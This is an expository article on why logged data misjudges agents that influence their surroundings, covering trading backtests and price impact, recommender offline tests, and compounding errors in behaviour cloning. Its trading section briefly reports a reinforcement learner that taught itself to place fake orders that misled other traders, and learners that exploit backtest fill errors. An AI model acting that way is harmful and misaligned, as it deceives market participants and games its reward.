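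Balch and colleagues don't conclude that either method is more realistic, because nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without the order. They note, however, that a lasting effect fits existing impact models better. Real impact also fades to some extent, so a replay could end up near the right price even though it doesn't model how the market responds to the order.

### The square-root law

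Large investors usually split an order into many small ones and trade them over hours or days. The best-supported regularity about the impact of the whole order is the *square-root law*:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the average price change between the start and end of the order, counted in the direction of the trade. Q is the order's size, V is the total volume traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), and Y is a constant of around 1. An order four times as large therefore has twice the impact. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, emphasize that trading speed hardly matters. Buying the same amount at 0.1% or at 1% of the market's volume moves the price about equally far. Afterwards the price falls back, and if the order carried no information about the share's value, little of the impact may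 remain, though researchers still disagree about how much.

The strongest evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used eight years of data on every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 stock samples. The estimates averaged 0.489, and their spread was about what sampling noise would produce if the true exponent were exactly 0.5. The average Y was 0.84.

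Other markets give less precise results. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) used 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. Its estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. But the data was anonymous, so the grouping of trades into large orders was inferred. *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) found exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 in several futures markets, using artificial large orders made by randomly assigning trades to invented traders. *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) found that the law held for over 80% of the data but not for the smallest orders, whose impact rose more steeply with size and depended on how long they took.

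Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the fact that past price changes barely predict future ones. A long run of purchases by one trader would by itself make the price predictable, so other traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. Bonart shows that the trader's accumulated impact must then behave like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

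Bouchaud and colleagues reply that this argument gives the spread of impact, while the law is about its average. They also doubt that an anonymous market could pick out each trader's orders well enough to adapt to them. On one reading of Bonart's theory, an isolated order placed long after the trader's previous one shouldn't follow the law, but data from their own firm, the hedge fund CFM, seems to show that such orders do. They prefer a mechanical explanation. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues also prefer one, based on Tokyo data, in *The “double” square-root law* (2025). *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) simulates fast traders who refill the order book between the slices of a large order, so no slice gets far into it.

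The dispute affects whether an engineer can fit the formula to other people's orders and use it for a new agent. If the cause is mechanical, the formula should work from the first day. Bonart's argument covers only strategies that have been running long enough for others to adapt, so a new agent's early impact could follow a different curve. Bonart also finds that impact grows in proportion to order size, rather than to its square root, when a trader's information is strong relative to the impact. This may apply to an agent with a good short-term signal.

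### How much to buy on a 15-point signal

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, Y is 0.5, and a signal correctly predicts a rise of 15 basis points. The law gives a peak impact of 100√(Q/V) basis points. The buyer doesn't pay the peak on every share, because the first ones trade near the original price. Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, work out the average for an order that trades at a steady rate. When a fraction u of the order is complete, impact is √u times its peak, and the average of √u from 0 to 1 is 2/3. The net gain in basis points is therefore

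15 − 66.7√(Q/V).

If $100 million of the share changes hands each day, the results are as follows, ignoring the cost of selling again later:

| Order as share of daily volume | Profit in the backtest | Average impact cost | Net gain | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | $833 |
| 2.25% | $3,375 | 10 points | 5 points | $1,125 |
| 5% | $7,500 | 14.9 points | 0.1 points | $46 |
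| 10% | $15,000 | 21.1 points | −6.1 points | −$6,082 |

Profit peaks when the order is 2.25% of daily volume, where the last dollar spent incurs 15 points of impact, equal to the signal's value. Profit falls to zero just above 5%. A backtest that ignores impact shows a 15-point gain at any order size, so the profit it reports keeps growing with the order.

Adding the formula to a backtest removes the worst of this error, but the best order size is sensitive to Y. As a fraction of daily volume, it is (15/Yσ)², with σ in basis points, so halving Y quadruples it. The two estimates of Y for Apple give best orders of 1.2% and 4.9% of daily volume. If the higher Y was right, a trader who used the lower one would lose about 5 basis points on every dollar traded.

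It is hard to measure price impact from one's own trades. *Impact is not just volatility* calculates that a manager who accounts for 1% of the market's volume has an impact of about 5% of volatility, which explains only around 0.25% of the variance in price changes. With an impact that small, a trader would need roughly 1,600 independent orders for the average measured impact to be two standard errors above zero.

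Impact can even look like profit. Just after the trader buys 2.25% of daily volume, impact alone has raised the price by 15 points, but the trader paid an average of only 10 points above the starting price. The account therefore shows a gain of 5 points even if the signal was worthless. Selling may erase that gain, but the price rise stays in the log, and a model trained on that log could learn that the signal predicts rises.

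### What a learner picks up from replay

A human trader may know to distrust a backtest that rewards enormous orders, but a reinforcement learner is trained to maximize the backtest's profit, even if that means exploiting an error in how it fills orders. If the backtest fills every share at the quoted price, for example, a learner with a profitable signal should buy as much as the rules allow.

Some backtests deduct the agent's trades from the order book but load a new recorded book at each step, so the shares the agent just bought are on sale again. In the example book, five orders of 180 shares would each fill at $585.94 if the recorded offers stayed the same, saving 36 cents a share compared with one order for 900. The agent would learn to split orders as if this removed their impact, however quickly the slices follow each other.

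Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained reinforcement learners on a bitcoin replay of this kind to sell 20 units within ten five-minute steps. The order was nearly as large as the median total of visible offers to buy, 20.9 units. Yet selling everything at once cost 0.21 basis points on average, compared with 0.39 for selling in equal slices. Ardaiz and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is partly due to a rule that gave sellers worse prices in the last two steps. The replay also left out how buyers would react to a sale that took nearly all their visible offers.

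The replay made dumping the whole order look cheap, but the learners didn't find this shortcut. All the learned policies cost more on average than either simple rule, and in 11 of 100 runs the basic learner never traded until the simulation forced it to.

An agent trained by replay can also learn to rely on signals that its own orders will distort. One common signal is *book imbalance*, the difference between the volume of buy orders and sell orders. Cheridito and Weiss note that the price is more likely to rise next when there is more volume on the buying side. The logged volume comes only from other traders, but once the agent is live, its own limit orders count too. If it posts a large sell order, the imbalance shifts towards selling, and traders who watch it may sell first and push the price down before the agent's order fills.

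An agent trained in a market that reacts to its orders can learn to use this effect. Byrd describes an earlier experiment in which a simple reinforcement learner traded in a simulated market. When it could cancel orders, it learned to place fake ones that misled the other traders, though nobody told it to. An agent would gain nothing by placing fake orders against recorded traders, who cannot see them.

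### Many traders with the same signal

Traders who each have a modest impact on the price can have a large one together. Suppose four funds find the same 15-point signal and each buys 2.25% of daily volume, the best size for one fund alone. Together they buy 9%. If the square-root law applies to that total, as Kurth and colleagues assume when they estimate costs for a whole industry, the average cost is 20 points, and each fund loses 5 points instead of gaining the 5 it expected. Even a backtest with a perfect impact formula would miss this if it included only the fund's own orders. The most profitable total is still 2.25%, or about 0.56% each, but no fund can tell from its own backtest how many others are trading on the signal.

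Something similar probably happened in August 2007, when many quantitative share-trading funds lost heavily within a few days while the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that one or more large funds had sold their positions in a hurry. Other funds had bet on and against many of the same shares, so the sales hurt them too. Some then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo inferred the trades from share prices and simulated strategies rather than the funds' own records. If they are right, past prices were a poor guide because the funds weren't all selling together when those prices were recorded.

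Traders with similar strategies can also create the pattern they profit from. Trend-following funds buy assets that have been rising, and their purchases push prices up further. Kurth and colleagues studied about 100 futures contracts and found that the fastest of the trend signals they compared had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.84 from 1995 to 2009, but only 0.12 from 2009 to 2025. They estimate that impact costs explain a drop of only about 0.1. Returns stayed flat even in a backtest with no costs and no delay, so the signal itself had weakened.

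The decline was concentrated in contracts whose minimum price step is small relative to their volatility. Kurth and colleagues argue that market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) became less willing to trade with trend followers in these contracts, so the funds traded less aggressively and stopped reinforcing the trends. This explanation fits the differences between contracts well, but they had no direct data on what the market makers held. They also accept that slow reactions to news create trends. If they are right, a backtest on data from before 2009 includes profits that depended on other funds' impact. A new fund would have collected those profits in the backtest, with no guarantee that the other funds would keep trading.

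### Recent studies and paper trading

Researchers who train trading agents know about this problem and handle it in different ways. Cheridito and Weiss observe that many reinforcement-learning studies model only direct impact or ignore impact altogether. They train their own agent in a simulated market where some traders respond to order-book imbalance. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) also rejects plain replay. In its simulator, the rates at which orders arrive and disappear depend on how many are already waiting, so the agent's purchases affect later orders. The simulator's settings come from data on France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. Byrd's system combines recorded orders with simulated traders who can react, and other researchers use generative models of the order book. All of these methods replace the assumption that the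 agent has no influence with assumptions about how other traders respond.

In *paper trading*, another popular test, the agent receives live prices and trades with pretend money. This removes look-ahead bias because the future prices don't exist yet. That is especially useful for agents built on language models, whose training text may describe the period a backtest covers. But a paper order never reaches the exchange, so other traders can't react to it, and the software has to fill it by one of the same rules as a backtest. In the sizing example, a paper account that fills orders at the current price would show a gain of 15 points on an order for 10% of daily volume, while a real account would lose 6 points.

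Paper trading doesn't reveal crowding either. If a thousand people test agents built on the same language model, the agents may all buy the same share on the same morning and record a profit, because none of their orders affects the price the others pay.

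## What does a recommender trained on past clicks not learn about its effect on users?

A recommender system picks the few items, out of thousands or millions, that a website shows each user. Its influence is less obvious than a trader's because no share price jumps when it acts. But people rarely click on things they never see, and what they see today may change what they want next month. Researchers still test most new recommenders on old clicks. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on such tests.

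### Hide, train, score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Clean the log. Researchers often drop users and items with fewer than some minimum number of interactions.
2. Hide part of it, either at random or by keeping back everything after a certain date. Hiding at random can cause look-ahead bias, because the model may train on a user's clicks from June and then have to predict one from May.
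3. Train the recommender on the rest.
4. Have it rank the items for each user, and score how high the hidden ones come. One common score, Recall@20, is the share of hidden items that appear in the top 20. Another, NDCG, gives more credit the nearer a hidden item is to the top.

Suppose a film site has four users and four films they haven't watched yet. The old recommender put the hit on everyone's home page and also put the documentary on Chloe's. A blank cell means the film wasn't on the user's page and the user wouldn't have liked it.

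| | Hit | Western | Documentary | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clicked | would like, not on her page | | |
| Ben | clicked | | would like, not on his page | |
| Chloe | ignored | | clicked | |
| Dev | clicked | | | would like, not on his page |

In the test, each new recommender picks one film per user without seeing the four clicks. The first recommender imitates the old one and picks the hit for everybody, so it scores 3 out of 4. The second picks the western for Ana, the documentary for Ben and Chloe, and the musical for Dev. It scores only 1 out of 4, even though all four users would enjoy its picks and only three would enjoy the first recommender's.

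The click log has no entry for Ana and the western, or for Ana and the musical, which she would dislike. The test counts both films as unwanted. This is harsher than the replay for Yahoo's front page, which discarded mismatches instead of counting them as failures. The same mistake is often made in training, since some popular methods learn to rank the items a user clicked above the ones they didn't.

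This distortion is called *exposure bias*. A log contains reactions only to what users saw, and the old recommender strongly influenced what they saw. Real logs have far more gaps than the example. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses two datasets, and the larger one, MovieLens, has ratings for only 0.18% of the possible pairs of users and films. Popular films have more of these ratings, so a recommender can score well by suggesting them.

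Otero and Parapar tried to fill some of the gaps with a language model. The model summarized each user's taste from past ratings, then judged films that any of 31 recommenders had suggested but the user had not rated. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Filling the gaps lowered the τ between the recommenders' scores and the popularity of their suggestions by about 0.2 when the model used both the summary and the ratings. With the ratings alone, the changes were small and went in both directions.

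On a second dataset, of only 10,000 well-known books, filling the gaps usually did not weaken the link with popularity and often strengthened it. The model could only add approval for books that were already popular. Otero and Parapar compared the model's judgements with users' ratings where these existed, and both ranked the recommenders in nearly the same order. The model's judgements of films without ratings are harder to check, so a weaker link with popularity is promising but does not prove that the test is more accurate.

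### Influences that a full table would still miss

In the film example, users' tastes were fixed, so a complete table would have been enough to pick the better recommender. A live recommender changes users' tastes, which changes the table.

A recommender changes what people see. On a live site, a new recommender might show a user named Ana a western that the old one didn't, and she would click on it. A test that uses only past clicks can't include that click. Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to clicks on items that the old recommender seldom displayed.

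A recommender may change what people like. Someone who hears a little jazz every day for six months may come to want more of it. The clicks held out for testing come from listeners who spent those months with the old recommender, so the test measures a new recommender against tastes that the old one helped to form.

People who left the site have no later clicks to hold out for testing, and data cleaning often removes those who barely used it. Suppose a recommender that favours sensational headlines gets 12 clicks per user each month but loses 5% of its users every month, while a calmer one gets 10 clicks and loses 2%. On any log of current users, the first looks 20% better. After six months of departures, the calmer one gets more clicks per month from its original users, and over 14 months it gets more from them in total.

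Finally, creators respond to the recommender. If a video site starts to favour short clips, people will probably make more of them, and the test can't include videos that don't exist yet. The advertisers who adjusted their bids in Bing's auctions responded in much the same way.

### Offline scores against better evidence

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked the usual test against two unusually complete sets of reactions. In the first, 51 active MovieLens users said how interested they were in films that several algorithms recommended. The second, KuaiRec, comes from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Its main log covers 16.3% of the possible user-video pairs for 7,176 users and 10,728 videos. A smaller part covers 99.6% of the pairs for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, because those users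 saw nearly all of the videos in a controlled process.

The researchers took 45 recommendation models and trained them in 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the configurations with many versions of the hidden-item test, then ranked them again using the dense reactions. Ignoring ties, τ converts into the share of pairs of recommenders that both rankings put in the same order:

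| Dataset | τ across all versions of the test | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | −0.08 to 0.43 | 46% to 72% |
| KuaiRec | −0.59 to −0.17 | 21% to 42% |

On KuaiRec, every version of the test got fewer than half the pairs right, which is worse than chance. A film site would probably care most about which recommender puts films of strong interest in the top ten. On MovieLens, τ for that measure never exceeded 0.29, and the model that ranked first on the dense reactions ranked no higher than 23rd in any version of the hidden-item test.

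It isn't clear why the results on KuaiRec were so poor. Its data have no usable time order, so Parajuli and colleagues had to hide interactions without regard to date. Some of the models also treated the fraction of a video watched as a rating. The researchers did not isolate the effect of either problem. The agreement on MovieLens may be overstated, since the films that users judged leaned towards popular ones. Even so, the two datasets show that we can't assume a high score on hidden clicks reflects what users want.

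Dense reaction data fills in missing outcomes, but it still comes from people the new recommender has never influenced. A live test includes at least their immediate response to it. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran a live test at the online shop OTTO. They trained a single model to predict both clicks and orders, with a setting that controls how much each goal counts. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly split the shop's users into five equal groups, each with a different setting. The groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

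Offline recall predicted clicks well. A 1% increase in Recall@20 was associated with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate, but also with a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to a purchase (95% interval: 0.04% to 0.37%). Ranking the five versions by offline recall would therefore have tended to put them in the correct order for click rate but in reverse order for purchases per click.

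Wilm and Normann expected this reversal because the two goals compete within the model, and the versions with higher recall still sold more. If the same rates held for a 10% increase in recall, clicks would rise by 9% and purchases per click would fall by 2%, so total purchases would rise by about 7%. They also found that another offline score, the share of correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order, did predict purchases per click. But they needed the live test to learn which offline score matched which result, and the test's two weeks were too short to show much about changing tastes, departing customers or new products.

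### Two years of simulated shopping

To study influence that builds up over months, many researchers simulate the users. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories, then simulated 24 more months of shopping. Each simulated purchase had a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, of coming from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user chose independently from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The recommender was retrained every month on the simulated purchases.

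As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, individual purchases became more diverse, while purchases as a whole mostly became more concentrated. Diversity was measured with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. The average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Collective diversity fell by up to 28%. The largest fall was under LightGCN, which filled its lists with the 20 most popular items, and at full adoption no other items sold. Under NeuMF, the most accurate model, collective diversity was about the same at full adoption as at none.

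"Diverse" has a narrow meaning here, because the individual coefficient covers only the items a person has bought. Someone who splits ten purchases evenly between coffee and tea scores 0, the same as someone who buys ten different things. So a lower coefficient may mean people spread their purchases more evenly over familiar items, without discovering anything new.

A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening from Last.fm and tracked the simulated users over time. At the end of the two years, higher adoption again mostly went with more diverse individual consumption. But at every fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell month after month. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

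That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. One of the adoption rates was zero, at which nobody ever follows a recommendation, and diversity fell there too. The recommender can't have caused that fall, so it must come from the rest of the model. A likely culprit is the formula for independent choices, which scores an item partly by

(the user's own Gini coefficient) × log(1 + the item's popularity).

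When a user's purchases become more uneven, the user is drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make the purchases even more uneven. This can happen with or without a recommender, so isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same point in time. That comparison mostly favours the recommender.

The results on concentration depend on the recommender and the market. On the Amazon data, one model raised the collective coefficient from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm the changes were much milder, and a model that suggests items similar to a user's past choices sent some listeners to obscure artists. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomized experiment with real shoppers that offers some support. In it, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found that recommendations at an online retailer made individual purchases more diverse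 and total purchases less diverse. But Barlacchi and colleagues also cite research on Spotify that found recommendations narrowed what individuals listen to.

Both simulations let users react to the recommender, but they leave out two of the influences described above. They copy the number of items each user buys each day from the real log, so no simulated user can lose interest and leave, or buy more because the suggestions are good. The catalogue is also fixed, so sellers and musicians can't respond to what the recommender favours.

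### Opinions on YouTube and X

The best-known worry about recommenders is that they push people towards extreme political views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next one from four recommendations. For a random half of participants, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, and for the rest, three did. Participants watched up to five videos, for about 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

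The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, most effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions in these three experiments were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. The fourth experiment gave people sequences of increasingly extreme videos and didn't find a substantial effect either.

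The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of first video did shift moderates' views, in some cases by two or three times that much. The null result is therefore good evidence against large, immediate effects on these two topics, but weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing. The experiments would miss a shift of 0.005 per session. Over fifty sessions, such shifts would add up to 0.25 if they accumulated, or to almost nothing if each faded before the next. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They do mention a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

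A recommender trained only on the clicks in the viewing data could also overestimate the partisan tastes of people who were shown slanted lists, when the main difference was in the videos they could choose from. Replacing one in four of the opposing videos with like-minded ones would raise the like-minded share of clicks by about 12 percentage points even if people clicked at random.

A longer experiment did find some change in opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a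 conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). It also made them 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on using X, which is direct evidence that a recommender affects who stays. It had no significant effect on party identification or hostility between the parties.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no change in political attitudes, so that result doesn't necessarily mean such algorithms have no political influence.

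The explanation is plausible but not proven. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, so they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. If the explanation is right, though, the algorithm has had a lasting effect on X's own data through these follows. A new recommender trained on the log couldn't distinguish them from follows of accounts that users had sought out themselves, unless the log also recorded which feed people were using when they followed an account.

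## What goes wrong when a policy trained on others' actions starts to act on its own?

A recommender may take months to change its users' tastes, but a policy that steers a car changes its own inputs within a second, because the camera's next image depends on where the car just went. This happens within a single run, long before anyone retrains the policy on new data.

This problem matters most for policies that learn by imitation. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind, an engineer records an expert at work and trains a model to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. The expert is the logging policy, and a held-out test measures how often the model agrees with the expert in situations the expert reached. Once deployed, the model faces the situations its own actions lead to.

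### One wrong move in ten thousand

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the logged situations, and each step of a task costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the policy's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Over T steps, it can reach T²ε. In outline:

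1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it stays in situations like those in the log. Its chance of making the first mistake at any given step is about ε.
2. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the log never covers. Training puts no limit on what it does there, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1.
3. A first mistake at step t therefore costs up to T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, or about half of T²ε. The full T²ε allows for mistakes that cluster at the start.

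Suppose a car on a mountain road makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 decisions. Each disagreement sends it off the road, and it can't get back. It spends an average of 0.5 steps off the road in a 10-second drive (100 steps) and 48 in a 100-second drive, nearly a hundred times as many in a drive ten times as long. If it could recover after one step, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1. Its agreement with the expert on held-out data is 99.99% whether or not it can recover.

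Models that generate text or other sequences have the same problem when each output becomes the next input. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula for one such case. The formula implies that a model that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output can make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 outputs.

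### Labels for the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training it on more laps by a human player didn't make the kart fall off less often. The laps were very similar, and a player who stays in the middle of the track never shows how to get back from the edge.

Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

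1. Train a policy on the expert's log.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε. If an expert could always bring the car back to normal with only five steps of added cost, the extra cost of the 100-second drive would be at most 0.5 steps instead of 48. DAgger teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, so it helps only where recovery is possible. On the mountain road, where nobody can get back, u is close to T and the guarantee is no better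 than before.

DAgger also helps less when the policy has little influence on its inputs. Ross and colleagues tested a handwriting reader that used its guess for each letter to help with the next one. It got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the letter, which earlier guesses couldn't change.

Human experts find it hard to give useful corrections when control keeps switching between them and the policy, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). The HG-DAgger variant of DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

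### When plain cloning is enough

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued that cloning often does much better than the T² bound suggests. The main conditions, according to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), are that the model can represent the expert's policy and learn it well from the data.

A simple case shows why these conditions help. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the engineer chooses among M candidate policies, one of which matches the expert exactly. Let p be a candidate's chance of departing from the expert at least once in a whole run. The engineer rejects every candidate that disagrees with the expert anywhere in n recorded runs. A candidate survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor has

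p ≤ ln(M/δ) / n.

A survivor takes extra steps only if it departs from the expert. If it does so with probability p in a run of T steps, it takes at most Tp extra steps on average. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, p is at most 0.17%, so a 1,000-step task takes at most 1.7 extra steps on average. For a given p, the bound now grows in proportion to T rather than T².

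Both results are correct. Ross and Bagnell take the per-step error rate ε as given, but longer recordings contain more labelled decisions, which lowers ε. If a fraction p of runs go wrong, and each of these typically contains one disagreement with the expert in its T steps, then ε is about p/T and T²ε is about Tp.

The condition that some candidate matches the expert is strong. When none does, errors can compound again, as *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* notes. The kart program used a simple linear formula that almost certainly couldn't match a human player, which may be another reason extra laps didn't help.

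Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are even harder to imitate. No candidate policy matches the expert's angles exactly, so every candidate deviates from the expert in every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. This growth comes from feedback between the system and a slightly wrong policy.

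The same work finds preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) casts more doubt on whether a different learning procedure can fix it. It recommends having the policy commit to several actions at a time, or collecting demonstrations that cover more than the expert's usual path.

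### Braking because the brake light is on

Besides making small random errors, a policy can learn a rule that predicts the expert's actions almost perfectly but is useless for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so a model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on.

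As an invented example, suppose a log has 1,000 frames in which the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop, before the light comes on, and on the first frame afterwards, before it goes off. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy on the log. On the road, the model controls the light instead of the driver. The light starts off, so the model never brakes.

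The extra information made the policy worse, because a model that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn to brake for the pedestrians ahead. De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with this input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but scored lower when it played.

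In an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V, a model that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when the models drove the car themselves, the first model covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had an average of 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other (with wide error margins).

The history also contains useful information, such as how fast other cars are approaching, so removing it isn't always a good solution. de Haan and colleagues instead train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then run it live with different subsets and compare the rewards. On two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Their alternative is to ask an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, but this didn't work on the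 Atari games. Both methods need information from outside the log.

### Two boxes and an expert who knew

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Hidden causes can also make a model misinterpret its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion* and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where it is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

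A model trained on this log can correctly predict what happens after the expert opens Box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in 1, given that the expert opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

In the log, the expert opened each box half the time, so when the model has to choose, it picks one at random, say Box 1. If it treats this choice as one more entry in the log, the same formula applies and it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is ½.

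The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the expert's chances of opening Box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The model didn't know where the prize was, so its own chance of opening Box 1 was ½ in both cases:

P(prize in 1, given that the model opened 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The first calculation *conditions* on the action, treating it as evidence about whatever led to it. The second treats the action as an *intervention*, written do(action), which can affect what happens later but is not evidence about what was already true. Telling them apart requires knowing the causal order. The log of boxes and prizes would look the same if someone had placed the prize in whichever box the model opened, and in that case the choice really would determine the prize's location.

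Over many rounds, self-delusion can stop a model from learning. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, its belief rises to 33%, because the six-to-one evidence from the choice outweighs the three-to-one evidence from the loss.

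In one of three sample runs with conditioning, the model played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. The stated odds wouldn't normally produce such an extreme run, since even a fully convinced imitator of this expert would play its favourite only 60% of the time. The calculation of beliefs doesn't depend on that run.

Unlike compounding error in cloning, self-delusion doesn't go away with unlimited data and a perfect model. Ortega and colleagues show that an engineer can remove it by letting the model act during training while an expert labels each situation with the action they would take. This resembles DAgger, but the expert has to know the facts hidden from the model.

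They consider the problem unsolved when only a log is available. If the model opens a different box from the one in the log, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that starts with the model's choice may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. The effect is small when observations soon reveal what the expert knew, but can be large when the observations are ambiguous.

### Driving on a recording and driving for real

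Researchers have compared prediction with action most thoroughly in driving. *Open-loop* evaluation gives a policy recorded scenes and scores its planned path, often by its distance from the path the human took. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this method can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. *Closed-loop* evaluation lets the policy drive, almost always in a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, as the default closed-loop benchmark.

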